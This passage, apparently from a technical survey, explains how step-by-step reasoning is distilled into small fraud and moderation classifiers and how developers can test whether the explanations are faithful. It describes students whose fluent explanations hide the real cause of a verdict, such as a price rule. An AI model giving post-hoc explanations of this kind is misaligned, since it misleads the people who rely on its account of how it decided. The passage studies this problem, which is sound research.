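# Distilling step-by-step reasoning into smaller classifiers, and testing whether their explanations are faithful

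## What a distilled reasoning classifier is and what a faithful explanation would be

A distilled reasoning classifier is a small language model that sorts cases into categories, such as fraudulent and legitimate orders, and writes a reason for each decision. Its developers train this model, the student, on text written by a larger model, the teacher. The student's verdict is the category it assigns. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that either model writes about one case. An explanation is any text given as the reason for a verdict, whether a full trace, a short summary or a list of evidence. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the verdict, and even a fluent, sensible one may not.

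A language model is a program that predicts text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, adds a token, and repeats. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A small model has a few hundred million parameters, and a large one has hundreds of billions. Developers first train a model on a broad range of text. They can then fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on examples of a single task, such as past orders labelled "fraud" or "legitimate".

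Two invented cases will recur. In one, a shop receives an online order for 940 dollars from a device the customer has not used before. The delivery address is far from the billing address, and the account is three years old. The student labels the order fraudulent, and its explanation cites the device and the address. In the other, a reader comments on a news report about a new place of worship. The reader names the religious group that will use the building and adds, "Such peaceful neighbours, as we all know." Taken literally, that is praise. The student labels the comment harmful, and its explanation is that the praise is sarcastic and insinuates that the group is violent.

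### From copying answers to copying reasoning

The word "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They trained a small network to match the probabilities that a large one gave to every category, including the wrong ones. Those probabilities carry information that a label alone lacks. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot. On a test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a small one trained normally made 146. The small network made 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities, which came without any reasons for them.

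Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the written steps in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked examples with intermediate steps before a question, and large models then wrote their own steps and solved many more mathematical word problems. The gain disappeared when the steps came after the answer, which suggests that the model was making some use of the text. Models far below 100 billion parameters did not benefit at the time and produced fluent but illogical chains. Wei and colleagues cautioned that which computations support an answer "remains an open question".

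Training on the reasoning steps got around the size limit. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) had a large teacher model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers, discarded the traces that reached a wrong answer, and fine-tuned a smaller student on the rest. On a set of school mathematics problems, an 11-billion-parameter student improved from 8 percent correct to 22 percent, while its teacher reached 57 percent. Others soon varied the method. For example, *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) made the label and the reasons separate training tasks. Magister and colleagues trained the student to produce the teacher's text followed by the answer. This training doesn't compare the text with the student's own computation, so it doesn't ensure that the reasons the student gives reflect how it reached its answer.

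Researchers often describe models that write before they answer as "slow thinking", as in *A Survey of Slow Thinking-based Reasoning LLMs* (2025). The label comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* contrasted quick intuition (System 1) with effortful deliberation (System 2). The analogy is loose. Intermediate text makes the right answer more probable as the next thing to generate, and, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this explanation doesn't require models to think like humans. Newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write a reasoning trace without being prompted to.

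### Why firms want the student to be small

A shop has very little time to judge the 940-dollar order. Stripe's fraud filter assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment and decides in under 100 milliseconds, according to *How we built it*, an engineer's account of the payment company's system. The filter is not a language model, but a language model in its place would face the same deadline. In content moderation, the pressure comes from the volume of decisions. Online platforms in the European Union must give users reasons for restricting their content and file those reasons in the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. The database has shown about 3.8 billion decisions over 180 days, or roughly 245 a second, and 43 percent of them involved no human.

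Reasoning before answering takes more compute even when two models are the same size. A label-only model, which learned from verdicts without any reasoning text, can read a case and give its verdict in a single pass. A model that reasons first needs another pass for every token it writes. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, calculated the difference for guard models, the classifiers that screen a language model's prompts or replies for harmful content. If a trace has T tokens, the reasoning guard needs at least T + 1 times as much compute as a label-only guard of equal size, and more if the reasoning guard is larger. With traces of about a hundred tokens, the gap is around two orders of magnitude. Timings in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) show a gap of the same order. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives rough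 delays that depend on hardware and input length: 10 to 70 milliseconds for small specialised models, and half a second to five seconds for large generative ones, which would miss the checkout deadline.

Firms can also combine the two. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two open reasoning classifiers, OpenAI acknowledged that such models are hard to run on all of a platform's content, and described using small, fast classifiers to choose what the reasoning model reviews. It also told developers that they could read the chain of thought to understand how the model reaches its decisions. This is a claim about faithfulness, and a low price or a good score is not evidence for it.

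### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a student judges 100,000 orders, of which 100 are fraudulent.

| | Flagged as fraud | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent orders | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate orders | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Recall is the share of fraudulent orders that the student catches, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged orders that are fraudulent, here 80 of 1,079, or about 7 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate orders that the student flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low when either one is low. Here it is 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same measures apply to moderation, with "harmful" in place of "fraudulent".

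Accuracy would hide this problem, because the student is right on 99 percent of orders, while a program that approved every order would be right on 99.9 percent and catch no fraud. The rates in the table follow an illustration in Stripe's *Payment fraud detection*. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, wrongly blocking 1 percent of the legitimate ones turns away about ten honest customers for every fraudster who tries to pay. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the figure Stripe gives for its own filter, the student would flag only about 100 honest orders, and its precision would rise to 44 percent with recall unchanged.

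Many classifiers compute a score for each case, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a case counts as fraud. Raising the threshold flags fewer honest customers but misses more fraud, so Na also reports recall at a fixed false-positive rate. This is the share of fraud the classifier catches when the threshold is set to keep false alarms at a rate the operator can tolerate. Two classifiers with equal F1 can differ widely on this measure.

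### Four properties that are easy to confuse

All of these numbers concern the verdict. A student could score perfectly on every one of them and attach any text it liked. Judging a verdict together with its explanation means keeping four properties apart:

- The verdict is correct: the order was in fact fraudulent.
- The explanation is plausible: it convinces a human reader.
- The explanation agrees with the verdict: someone who read only the text would expect the answer "fraud".
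- The explanation is faithful: it reflects what caused the student to answer "fraud".

Suppose the fraudsters in the student's training data kept their orders just under 1,000 dollars to avoid manual review. The student learned this pattern and now flags almost any order between 900 and 1,000 dollars. The 940-dollar order is fraud, so the verdict is correct. The explanation cites a new device and a distant address, which fraud analysts look for, so it is plausible. Both details point towards fraud, so it also agrees with the verdict. But it is unfaithful, because the student based its verdict on the price. A counterfactual edit, which is a small change to a case to test how the verdict responds, can show this. Changing the device to a familiar one and the address to the customer's home leaves the verdict as fraud. Restoring both original details and lowering the price to 640 dollars changes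 the verdict to legitimate.

The shop would wrongly conclude from that explanation that regular customers on their usual devices are safe from false alarms, when any of them who spends 940 dollars is at risk.

The same problem can arise with the comment about the religious group. The comment may be sarcastic and the verdict correct, even though the student relied only on the group's name, which appeared mostly in abusive comments in its training data. The student would then also flag a sincere thank-you to the group, and group members who write about themselves would lose posts for reasons that appear in none of the explanations.

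Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard distinction between plausible and faithful explanations in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. One of their examples is a text generator that learns from sample explanations to justify a model's decisions after the fact. Its output will tend to be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it.

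Two rules for testing follow from their account. First, people cannot grade faithfulness by reading explanations, because they would have to know already how the model decided, and then they would not need the explanation. Second, the test should not use correct labels, because wrong verdicts also have causes that an explanation can report faithfully. Suppose the student wrongly flags an honest order because its total is just under 1,000 dollars, and explains that such orders are usually fraud. That explanation is faithful, and it is useful to whoever has to repair the student.

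Explanations can help people work better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system decides.

Agreement between the reasoning and the verdict is the property most easily mistaken for faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two routes to a verdict. In the first, the case shapes the reasoning and the reasoning shapes the verdict. In the second, the model goes straight from the case to the verdict, and the reasoning is post-hoc, meaning that it justifies a verdict reached without it. Both routes can produce the same transcript, so telling them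 apart requires altering the reasoning and checking whether the verdict changes. Disagreement is more informative, because if the reasoning ends with the conclusion that the three-year-old account makes the order look safe, but the verdict is fraud, something outside the reasoning probably determined the verdict.

Even reasoning that does steer the verdict may leave out something important. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore also require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. They break this into four criteria. The steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing a step with its opposite would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the steps. The account must be complete, with no critical cause missing. And the reasoning should be sound by the standards of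 its field. In one of their examples, a triangle's sides add up to 30 centimetres, but a false hint in the question gives the sum as 32. A model may copy 32 into the last line of its working and never mention the hint.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three criteria. Barez and colleagues concede that it is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, yet they also call the four criteria jointly necessary. For a classifier, soundness seems not to be required, because if the student follows a foolish rule about prices, a faithful explanation has to show that rule.

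Completeness also needs a sensible limit. A fraud filter that weighs a thousand characteristics cannot list them all, and Barez and colleagues do not ask a model to write out every internal computation. An explanation of the 940-dollar verdict may leave out hundreds of minor signals, but it must mention the price if the price decided the verdict.

Published research often blurs these distinctions. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and found that about 22 percent made a central claim that depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe studies that count a case as faithful when the reasoning and the answer are both correct or both incorrect, which tests correctness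 instead. They also warn that some people call a text "faithful" if it sticks to the input. An explanation that cites the new device is faithful to the order in that sense, because the device really is new, even if it had no effect on the verdict.

Researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results for the same model. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation method would be faithful on every input, and proposed measuring how faithful a method is for particular models and kinds of input. For example, a student's explanations might be reliable for small orders but misleading for orders just under 1,000 dollars.

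## Collecting and filtering the teacher's reasoning

A student trains on examples that each contain a case, a reasoning trace and a verdict. The shop already has the cases and verdicts, because it knows which of its past orders were fraudulent, but the teacher has to supply the traces. Developers choose a teacher, write a prompt that contains the policy, sample one or several traces per case, discard the bad ones and balance the categories. Their main choice is whether to show the teacher the correct verdict before it writes a trace.

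### Teacher, prompt and samples

A teacher has to be able to do the task. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) used a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters to write traces for much smaller students, a procedure they called Fine-tune-CoT. On StrategyQA, a test made up of yes-or-no questions, the teacher got 54 percent right, barely better than guessing. A student with 6.7 billion parameters reached 55 percent after training on the teacher's traces, while the same model reached 65 percent after training on the answers alone. On another two-way task, working out whether a coin still shows heads after a series of flips, the teacher got 93 percent right, and the student reached 99 percent with traces and 72 percent with answers alone. These models are obsolete, but the results suggest testing a candidate teacher on a few hundred labelled cases before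 paying for traces.

General-purpose teacher models sometimes refuse to work on harmful text. When Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested several as guard models in *GuardReasoner*, GPT-4 refused 25 percent of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 46 percent, apparently because the requests quoted harmful content. Newer models may behave differently, but any such refusals remove traces from the harmful category, where a moderation student needs them most. Some developers don't use a larger model as the teacher. In ARBITER, for example, the student trains on traces it wrote itself.

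The prompt should contain the policy, because otherwise the teacher applies whatever notion of fraud or harm it picked up in training. The shop's policy might treat a distant delivery address as a reason to block an order only when the order also comes from a new device. A trace on the 940-dollar order then has to mention both, which a reader can check. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) describes a version of this for text classification. The researchers put a set of written rules in the prompt with each text and asked the teacher for its reasoning and a label. They drew up to four traces per text and kept the first one with the correct label. If all four were wrong, they marked the text as hard and left it out of this stage of training. The trained student reads texts without the rules, so it has to store the policy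 in its parameters, and changing the policy requires new traces and retraining. ConsisGuard, a method for guard models, also filters traces by whether they are grounded in the policy.

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so one prompt can yield many different traces. In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023) drew 30 traces per question from GPT-3 to train a student with 1.3 billion parameters, and dropped those with wrong answers. The student reached 67 percent accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option questions, compared with 60 percent when trained without traces and 50 percent when trained with a single trace per question. On CommonsenseQA, however, a single trace did about as well as 30. Raising the number from 30 to 50 gave little or no improvement on any of the three question sets they used.

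A few thousand different cases may be enough to train the smaller model. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that guard models trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter teacher, improved rapidly between 1,000 and 2,500 examples and gained little beyond 5,000.

### Showing or hiding the correct verdict

Liu and colleagues started with four public datasets of prompts and replies that had human labels but no reasoning. For each case, they gave the teacher, GPT-4o, the user's prompt, the language model's reply and the correct labels, and had it write the missing reasoning steps. They instructed it to use small steps and a fixed format, and to keep its reasoning consistent with the conclusion. The resulting corpus has 127,544 examples and 460,659 steps, or about 3.6 steps per example.

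| Source dataset | Labelled cases | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTrain | 86,759 | 86,759 |
| BeaverTailsTrain | 27,186 | 27,186 |
| AegisTrain | 10,798 | 10,798 |
| ToxicChatTrain | 5,082 | 2,801 |

Showing the teacher the correct label leaves few cases without a valid trace. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes a similar run in which gpt-5-mini received each question with its correct answer and produced a valid trace for 2,408 of 2,674 cases (90 percent) within two attempts.

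The drawback of giving the teacher the correct answer is that every trace justifies that answer. If the label is "fraud", the teacher picks out details that support it. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tested how strongly a supplied answer steers the text by replacing the correct answer in the teacher's prompt with a randomly chosen wrong one. The teacher ended on that wrong answer in 59 percent of cases, about 46 percentage points above chance.

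Real labels contain mistakes too. Annotators working with Liu and colleagues overturned some of the labels in public moderation benchmarks. A teacher that sees a wrong label may write a fluent defence of it, and the student then learns both the error and an argument for it. If the developer hides the label, the teacher can reach a different answer, and the developer can then send the case to a person.

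Developers sometimes tell the teacher to keep the answer to itself while it reasons. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that this increases the dependence it is meant to remove. They measured how much a visible answer narrows the choice of each next token:

A = (1/T) × Σ [ H(next token | question, trace so far) − H(next token | question, answer, trace so far) ]

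T is the number of tokens in the trace, and the sum runs over all of them. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one next token is possible and grows as more become likely. A large A means the answer determined much of what the model wrote. On a scale set by reference texts, ordinary traces written with the answer shown scored 47.5. Telling the model to conceal the answer raised the score to 52.5, even though slightly fewer of the answer's words appeared in the text. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model can avoid an answer only by keeping track of it. Their remedy is to have the model first write a skeleton of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" without the number, and then fill it in. This lowered the score to 33.3. SCOTT, another method, changes how the teacher selects its tokens.

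The effect on students varied widely. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 70 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems before training and 33 percent after training on traces the teacher wrote with the answer shown. The drop was partly due to the training data containing little comparable mathematics. On open-ended chat requests, training on answer-shown traces led to a score of 44.0, compared with 45.2 for traces written without the answer. In both experiments the "answer" was a whole written reply. A fraud label is a single word, so it gives the teacher far less to copy, but it still determines which conclusion the trace must argue for.

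Multiple-choice questions are closer to classification. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of trace on questions with up to ten options, using students of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Students did better when the teacher first tried each question without the answer, and saw the answer only if it got the question wrong, than when every trace explained a supplied answer. After a wrong attempt, the teacher either wrote a new explanation or continued its failed trace until it reached the right option.

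Continuing failed traces helped only slightly. Students averaged 52.5 percent with corrected traces and 51.6 percent when the wrong traces were kept uncorrected, and the difference vanished when students had less room to reason. The poor result for supplied answers may also stem from the prompt, which forbade the teacher to reveal that it had the answer. Peng and colleagues found that a similar instruction backfired.

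Corrected traces may also be poor examples of explanations. The teacher is prompted to write as though it had noticed its own mistake, so the reason it gives for changing its answer was added because it had the correct label. Goncharov and colleagues also cut traces after 8,192 characters, which shortened about a fifth of them. This removes the correction at the end of the trace, so a student can learn to argue for one option and then answer with another. The fraud-detection method FraudCoT uses wrong traces differently.

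If people will read the student's explanations, hiding the label from the teacher is the better default. Developers who reveal it for difficult cases should record which traces were produced that way. Hiding the label does not guarantee a faithful trace, since the teacher may still choose an answer first and justify it afterward.

Hiding the label also reduces the training data. Li, Hessel and colleagues discarded 40, 45 and 34 percent of the traces on their three question sets because the answers were wrong. The losses are concentrated in the hardest cases. If the teacher classifies "Such peaceful neighbours, as we all know" as sincere praise in all four attempts, the comment drops out of the training data, and the student learns about harm mainly from openly abusive comments.

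### What filtering by correct answer lets through

When the teacher can't see the label, developers usually keep only the traces that reach the correct answer, as Magister and colleagues did. Ho and colleagues used the same filter and then checked the remaining traces by hand. On questions about dates, with five or six options each, 28 percent of the traces with correct answers contained incorrect or misleading steps.

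Students trained on the hand-checked traces alone did 5 to 11 points worse than students trained on everything that had passed the filter, because the stricter selection left fewer examples. With equal numbers of examples, the students trained on hand-checked traces did 5 to 8 points better. More examples can therefore make up for faulty reasoning when the only goal is a correct answer, but not when the explanations also have to be sound, because the student learns to write the faulty steps as well.

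The filter is weaker when there are fewer possible answers, because bad reasoning is then more likely to reach the right one by luck. Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 traces, 600 sound and 400 unsound. The sound traces reach the correct verdict 95 percent of the time, so the filter keeps 570 of them. The unsound traces are effectively guesses.

| Setting | Sound traces kept | Unsound traces kept | Unsound share of what remains |
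|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, random guesses | 570 | 100 | 15% |
| Two labels, random guesses | 570 | 200 | 26% |
| Two labels, 99% of cases legitimate, every guess "legitimate" | 570 | 396 | 41% |

The last row shows the shop's situation if 1 percent of its orders are fraudulent. When the teacher has no good evidence that an order is fraudulent, it will probably label the order legitimate, and that label will be correct 99 percent of the time. The filter then removes 4 unsound traces and 30 sound ones, so the share of unsound traces rises slightly above the original 40 percent. Only about 6 of the 966 remaining traces concern fraud.

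Balancing the categories before the teacher starts gives the student more fraud to learn from, but many of the traces for legitimate orders are still unsound. With 500 orders of each kind and the same teacher, 285 fraud traces pass the filter, all of them sound, because the teacher's habit of answering "legitimate" gives the wrong answer on every fraudulent order. On the legitimate orders, 285 sound traces and 200 unsound ones pass, so the unsound share is still 41 percent. The student would therefore learn worse reasons for approving orders than for blocking them. Fraud is also 50 times as common in the balanced file as in the shop, so the shop should set the student's threshold using orders in their natural proportions.

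Repeated attempts weaken the filter further. *Structured Prompt Optimization* keeps the first correct trace out of four attempts, so a teacher that guesses at random between two labels would get a trace accepted for 94 percent of cases (1 − (1/2)⁴). Requiring at least three of the four attempts to be correct would lower this to 31 percent, but would also discard more of the hard cases. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent. Neither rule tests the reasoning itself, so someone still has to read a sample of the accepted traces for each verdict.

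### Larger teachers and usable traces

A stronger teacher gets more cases right, but its traces may be harder for a small student to learn from. Researchers call this the capacity gap. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. The researchers found no simple rule for matching teachers with students by size or model family.

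*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) questions how earlier studies measured the capacity gap. Those studies compared distilled students with one another but not with the same models before distillation. When Kajitsuka and colleagues added that comparison for mathematics, most of the students were worse than before distillation. One earlier study had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which discarded the stronger teacher's additional correct traces.

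For their own experiment, they chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 percentage points on average. They compared teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters, using all of each teacher's correct traces. Distillation helped consistently on 11 of the tasks, and on 8 of those they saw signs of a capacity gap. The smallest students performed better with the smaller teacher, but its advantage shrank or reversed as student size increased. They also compared two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one that writes short traces and one that writes long ones, and saw the same pattern on only 2 of 10 tasks.

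When two teachers differed widely in accuracy, however, the stronger one produced students that were at least as good. Much of its advantage came from supplying more correct traces. On two tasks it supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many, and its lead largely disappeared when both teachers had to use the same problems. Most of these results come from single training runs with about 100 test cases per task, so the counts are rough. Kajitsuka and colleagues advise developers to check first that distillation improves on the untrained student, and then to prefer the stronger teacher if the difference is large. When a task has only two labels, the number of traces that pass the filter is a poor measure of that difference, because even a teacher that guesses at random keeps half of its traces.

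Other researchers select individual traces instead of teachers. *LARK* (2026) notes that correct traces for the same question can differ in how much they teach a particular student. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. If the teacher's style is unfamiliar, the student's small deviations from it accumulate over a long trace, until the student is continuing a text unlike any it saw in training. The paper's method therefore has the teacher write several candidate traces and uses the student's probabilities to choose among the correct ones.

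In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) test directly whether a student can use a trace. They give the student the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of a correct solution and let it finish four times from each point. The trace's recovery score for that student is the share of the twelve attempts that succeed. Across the same 1,000 traces, the average score was 71.0 percent for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5 percent for one with 1.7 billion and 91.9 percent for one with 4 billion.

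Nearly all of the improvement came from traces that were difficult for the smallest student. The researchers picked 500 "fragile" traces and 500 "robust" ones of similar length. Between the smallest student and the largest, recovery rose from 48 to 85 percent on the fragile traces and from 94 to 99 percent on the robust ones. For the smallest student, recovery was 66 percentage points higher on robust traces than on fragile ones after a quarter of the solution, and 23 points higher after three quarters. Li, Guo and colleagues propose rewriting traces with low recovery or breaking them into smaller steps.

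They ran this test on mathematics and code, where a lucky guess is rarely right. In fraud detection, a student that guesses at random would recover half of all traces. A student may also answer "fraud" correctly without using the teacher's text, as the student in the earlier example did by relying on the price. A shop that uses this test should therefore compare each recovery score with how often the student classifies the same order correctly without the trace.

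## Training the student on reasoning and verdicts

After filtering the examples, the developer can train the student to write the trace first, the verdict first, or each separately. This choice determines whether the student's written reasoning can affect its verdict.

### The formats and their losses

Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a loss computed at each token of the teacher's output. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigned to that token. It is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

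In the formulas below, x is the case, r is the trace and y is the correct verdict. P(y | x) is the probability the student gives to y after reading x. A label-only model minimises

L = −log P(y | x)

A student that writes its reasoning before its verdict minimises

L = −log P(r | x) − log P(y | x, r)

GuardReasoner trains its student this way, as did Magister and colleagues. The last term of the loss trains the student to predict the verdict after reading both the case and the trace, so the trace can affect the verdict. The loss does not require it to, because the student can also predict "fraud" from the order alone.

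In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a distilled student answering four-option medical questions gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.64 before it had written any reasoning, compared with 0.75 for the same model before distillation. Partway through the reasoning, the probability dipped to 0.49 in the distilled model and 0.69 in the original. Distillation therefore weakened the model's initial preference, although that preference still predicted the answer far better than chance.

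A student that gives its verdict first minimises

L = −log P(y | x) − log P(r | x, y)

This student writes its verdict before its reasoning and cannot change it afterward, so the reasoning is necessarily post-hoc. An operator who doesn't need the explanation can stop generation after the verdict.

The remaining format makes the verdict and the reasoning two separate tasks. The developer puts a short prefix in front of each case, and the student learns to answer "label" with a verdict and "rationale" with a trace:

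L = −log P(y | x, "label") − λ log P(r | x, "rationale")

The number λ sets how much the reasoning task counts. The student produces its verdict and its reasoning in separate runs, and neither run uses the other's output, so the student may label the 940-dollar order fraudulent and then explain why it looks legitimate. CasCoD, another method, also splits the training in two, but its student gets the reasoning as input before it answers.

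In every format, the reasoning traces and the verdicts adjust the same parameters. Training on traces can therefore change a student's verdicts even when the reasoning it writes about a particular order doesn't affect the verdict for that order.

### Distilling step-by-step

Hsieh and colleagues introduced the two-task format for distillation in 2023. Their teacher, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model, wrote a label and a rationale for each case after seeing about ten worked examples. The students were T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. In two of the four datasets, e-SNLI and the harder ANLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The others were CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems.

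The method reduced the amount of labelled data the student needed. A 220-million-parameter student trained on 12.5 percent of e-SNLI, about 69,000 examples, outperformed the same model trained on all 549,367 examples with labels alone. To do the same on the other datasets, the student needed 25 percent of the examples for ANLI, 75 percent for CommonsenseQA and 80 percent for SVAMP. The reductions were similar when the labels came from the teacher instead of people.

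Small students also outperformed their teacher, PaLM. The 220-million-parameter model did so on e-SNLI with only 0.1 percent of the data, about 550 examples. The 770-million-parameter model did so on ANLI with 80 percent of the data, and the 11-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA. These results don't suggest that the students reasoned better than PaLM, because they were trained for each task while PaLM was given only a handful of worked examples.

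Hsieh and colleagues also compared their format with a single sequence in which the reasoning comes before the label. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the 220-million-parameter student trained on all the data:

| Training format | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Reasoning, then label | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Two separate tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

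Writing the reasoning before the label barely helped, and on two datasets it did slightly worse than no reasoning. The two-task student improved on all four datasets, by 6 percentage points on ANLI, even though it gave its labels without writing any reasoning. Rationales from a much smaller teacher, with 20 billion parameters, still raised accuracy on ANLI to 48.2 percent. These models are obsolete, but the result raises the question of what a student gains from reasoning it never uses to choose a label.

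### What the student takes from the teacher's text

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) fine-tuned three small models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and QuaRel, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics. They gave a 7-billion-parameter teacher each question with its correct answer, and it wrote a rationale averaging about 36 tokens. They varied the rationale's position and what they kept of it. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three students.

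| Text added to the label in training | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 58 | 70 |
| Rationale before the label | 70 | 66 | 74 |
| Rationale before the label, words shuffled | 27 | 39 | 33 |
| Rationale after the label | 72 | 71 | 77 |
| Rationale after the label, words shuffled | 71 | 69 | 76 |
| 15 key tokens after the label | 73 | 72 | 78 |
| 15 words similar to the label, after it | 67 | 58 | 69 |

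All three students did better on all three datasets when the rationale came after the label. Such a student can answer before writing any reasoning, so the improvement must come from how training changed its parameters. Wadhwa and colleagues found a sign of this inside GPT-2, which processes text in a series of layers. On questions that every version got right, the version trained with rationales after the label usually gave the correct answer a probability above 0.6 by layer 32. The version trained with rationales before the label took until layer 39, and the one trained without rationales took until layer 44.

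Shuffling the words of the rationale tested whether the student needs an argument or only its vocabulary. Accuracy fell by at most 3 points for any student when the rationale came after the label, but it fell sharply when the rationale came first, an order in which the student has to produce the scrambled text itself before answering. On QuaRel it dropped to 33 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so many of the outputs probably contained no usable answer.

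Wadhwa and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced random tokens in the rationale with a blank marker. Masking up to about 20 percent of the tokens made little difference, whether the rationale came before or after the label. When the rationale came first, accuracy fell quickly once 40 percent was masked, and at 60 percent the student did worse than one trained on labels alone. It often wrote long runs of blanks and reached the length limit. When the rationale came after the label, the student kept some advantage over one trained on labels alone until more than 60 percent was masked, and it never did worse.

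Wadhwa and colleagues chose the 15 key tokens with integrated gradients, which estimates how strongly each token of the rationale influences a model's prediction of the label, and kept those with the highest scores. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can throw a baseball faster, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster". The 15 tokens worked as well as the full rationale, even in random order. Words that human annotators picked as necessary helped less, raising accuracy on QuaRel to 73 percent. Words that merely resembled the label didn't help, so the tokens have to connect the question with its answer.

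The tokens also have to belong to the right case. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, attached two outputs to one language model: a classifier that reads only the input, and a text generator that learns the teacher's rationales and is switched off after training. Their loss is the weighted sum

L = β × classification loss + α × reasoning loss

Averaged over seven language-understanding tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 77.3 when trained without rationales and 81.6 when trained with them. When the researchers gave each case a rationale written for a different case, the score fell to 65.1, lower than with no rationales. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.3 without rationales, 87.5 with them, and 82.5 with mismatched ones. These results come from single training runs, and the average gain ranged from 0.65 to 5.47 percent across four models. For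 a student that doesn't read the rationale before answering, training on the wrong rationale thus does much more harm than scrambling the order of its words, which does little.

Plausibly, the student learns from the rationale which features of a case matter. Suppose the teacher's fraud traces often mention new devices and distant addresses. To predict those words, the student must represent the device and the address internally, and it can then use the same representation to reach its verdict. Wadhwa and colleagues ruled out some explanations but say they haven't fully characterised the mechanism, and they tested only English multiple-choice questions.

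If a vendor reports that adding reasoning to the training data improved a classifier's accuracy, the verdicts may have improved without depending on the explanations. A verdict-first student's explanation could still name the real causes, because the same traces shaped both the verdict and the explanation. But the student that flags orders just under 1,000 dollars could have learned its price rule from the labels and learned to mention devices from the traces. Its accuracy would not show whether its explanations name the real causes.

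Reasoning-first training raised CommonsenseQA scores by about 3 points in Wadhwa and colleagues' study but lowered them by almost 1 point in Hsieh and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and teachers, and only one of the teachers saw the correct answers, so the format alone cannot explain the gap. The training loss may also contribute.

### When reasoning outweighs the verdict

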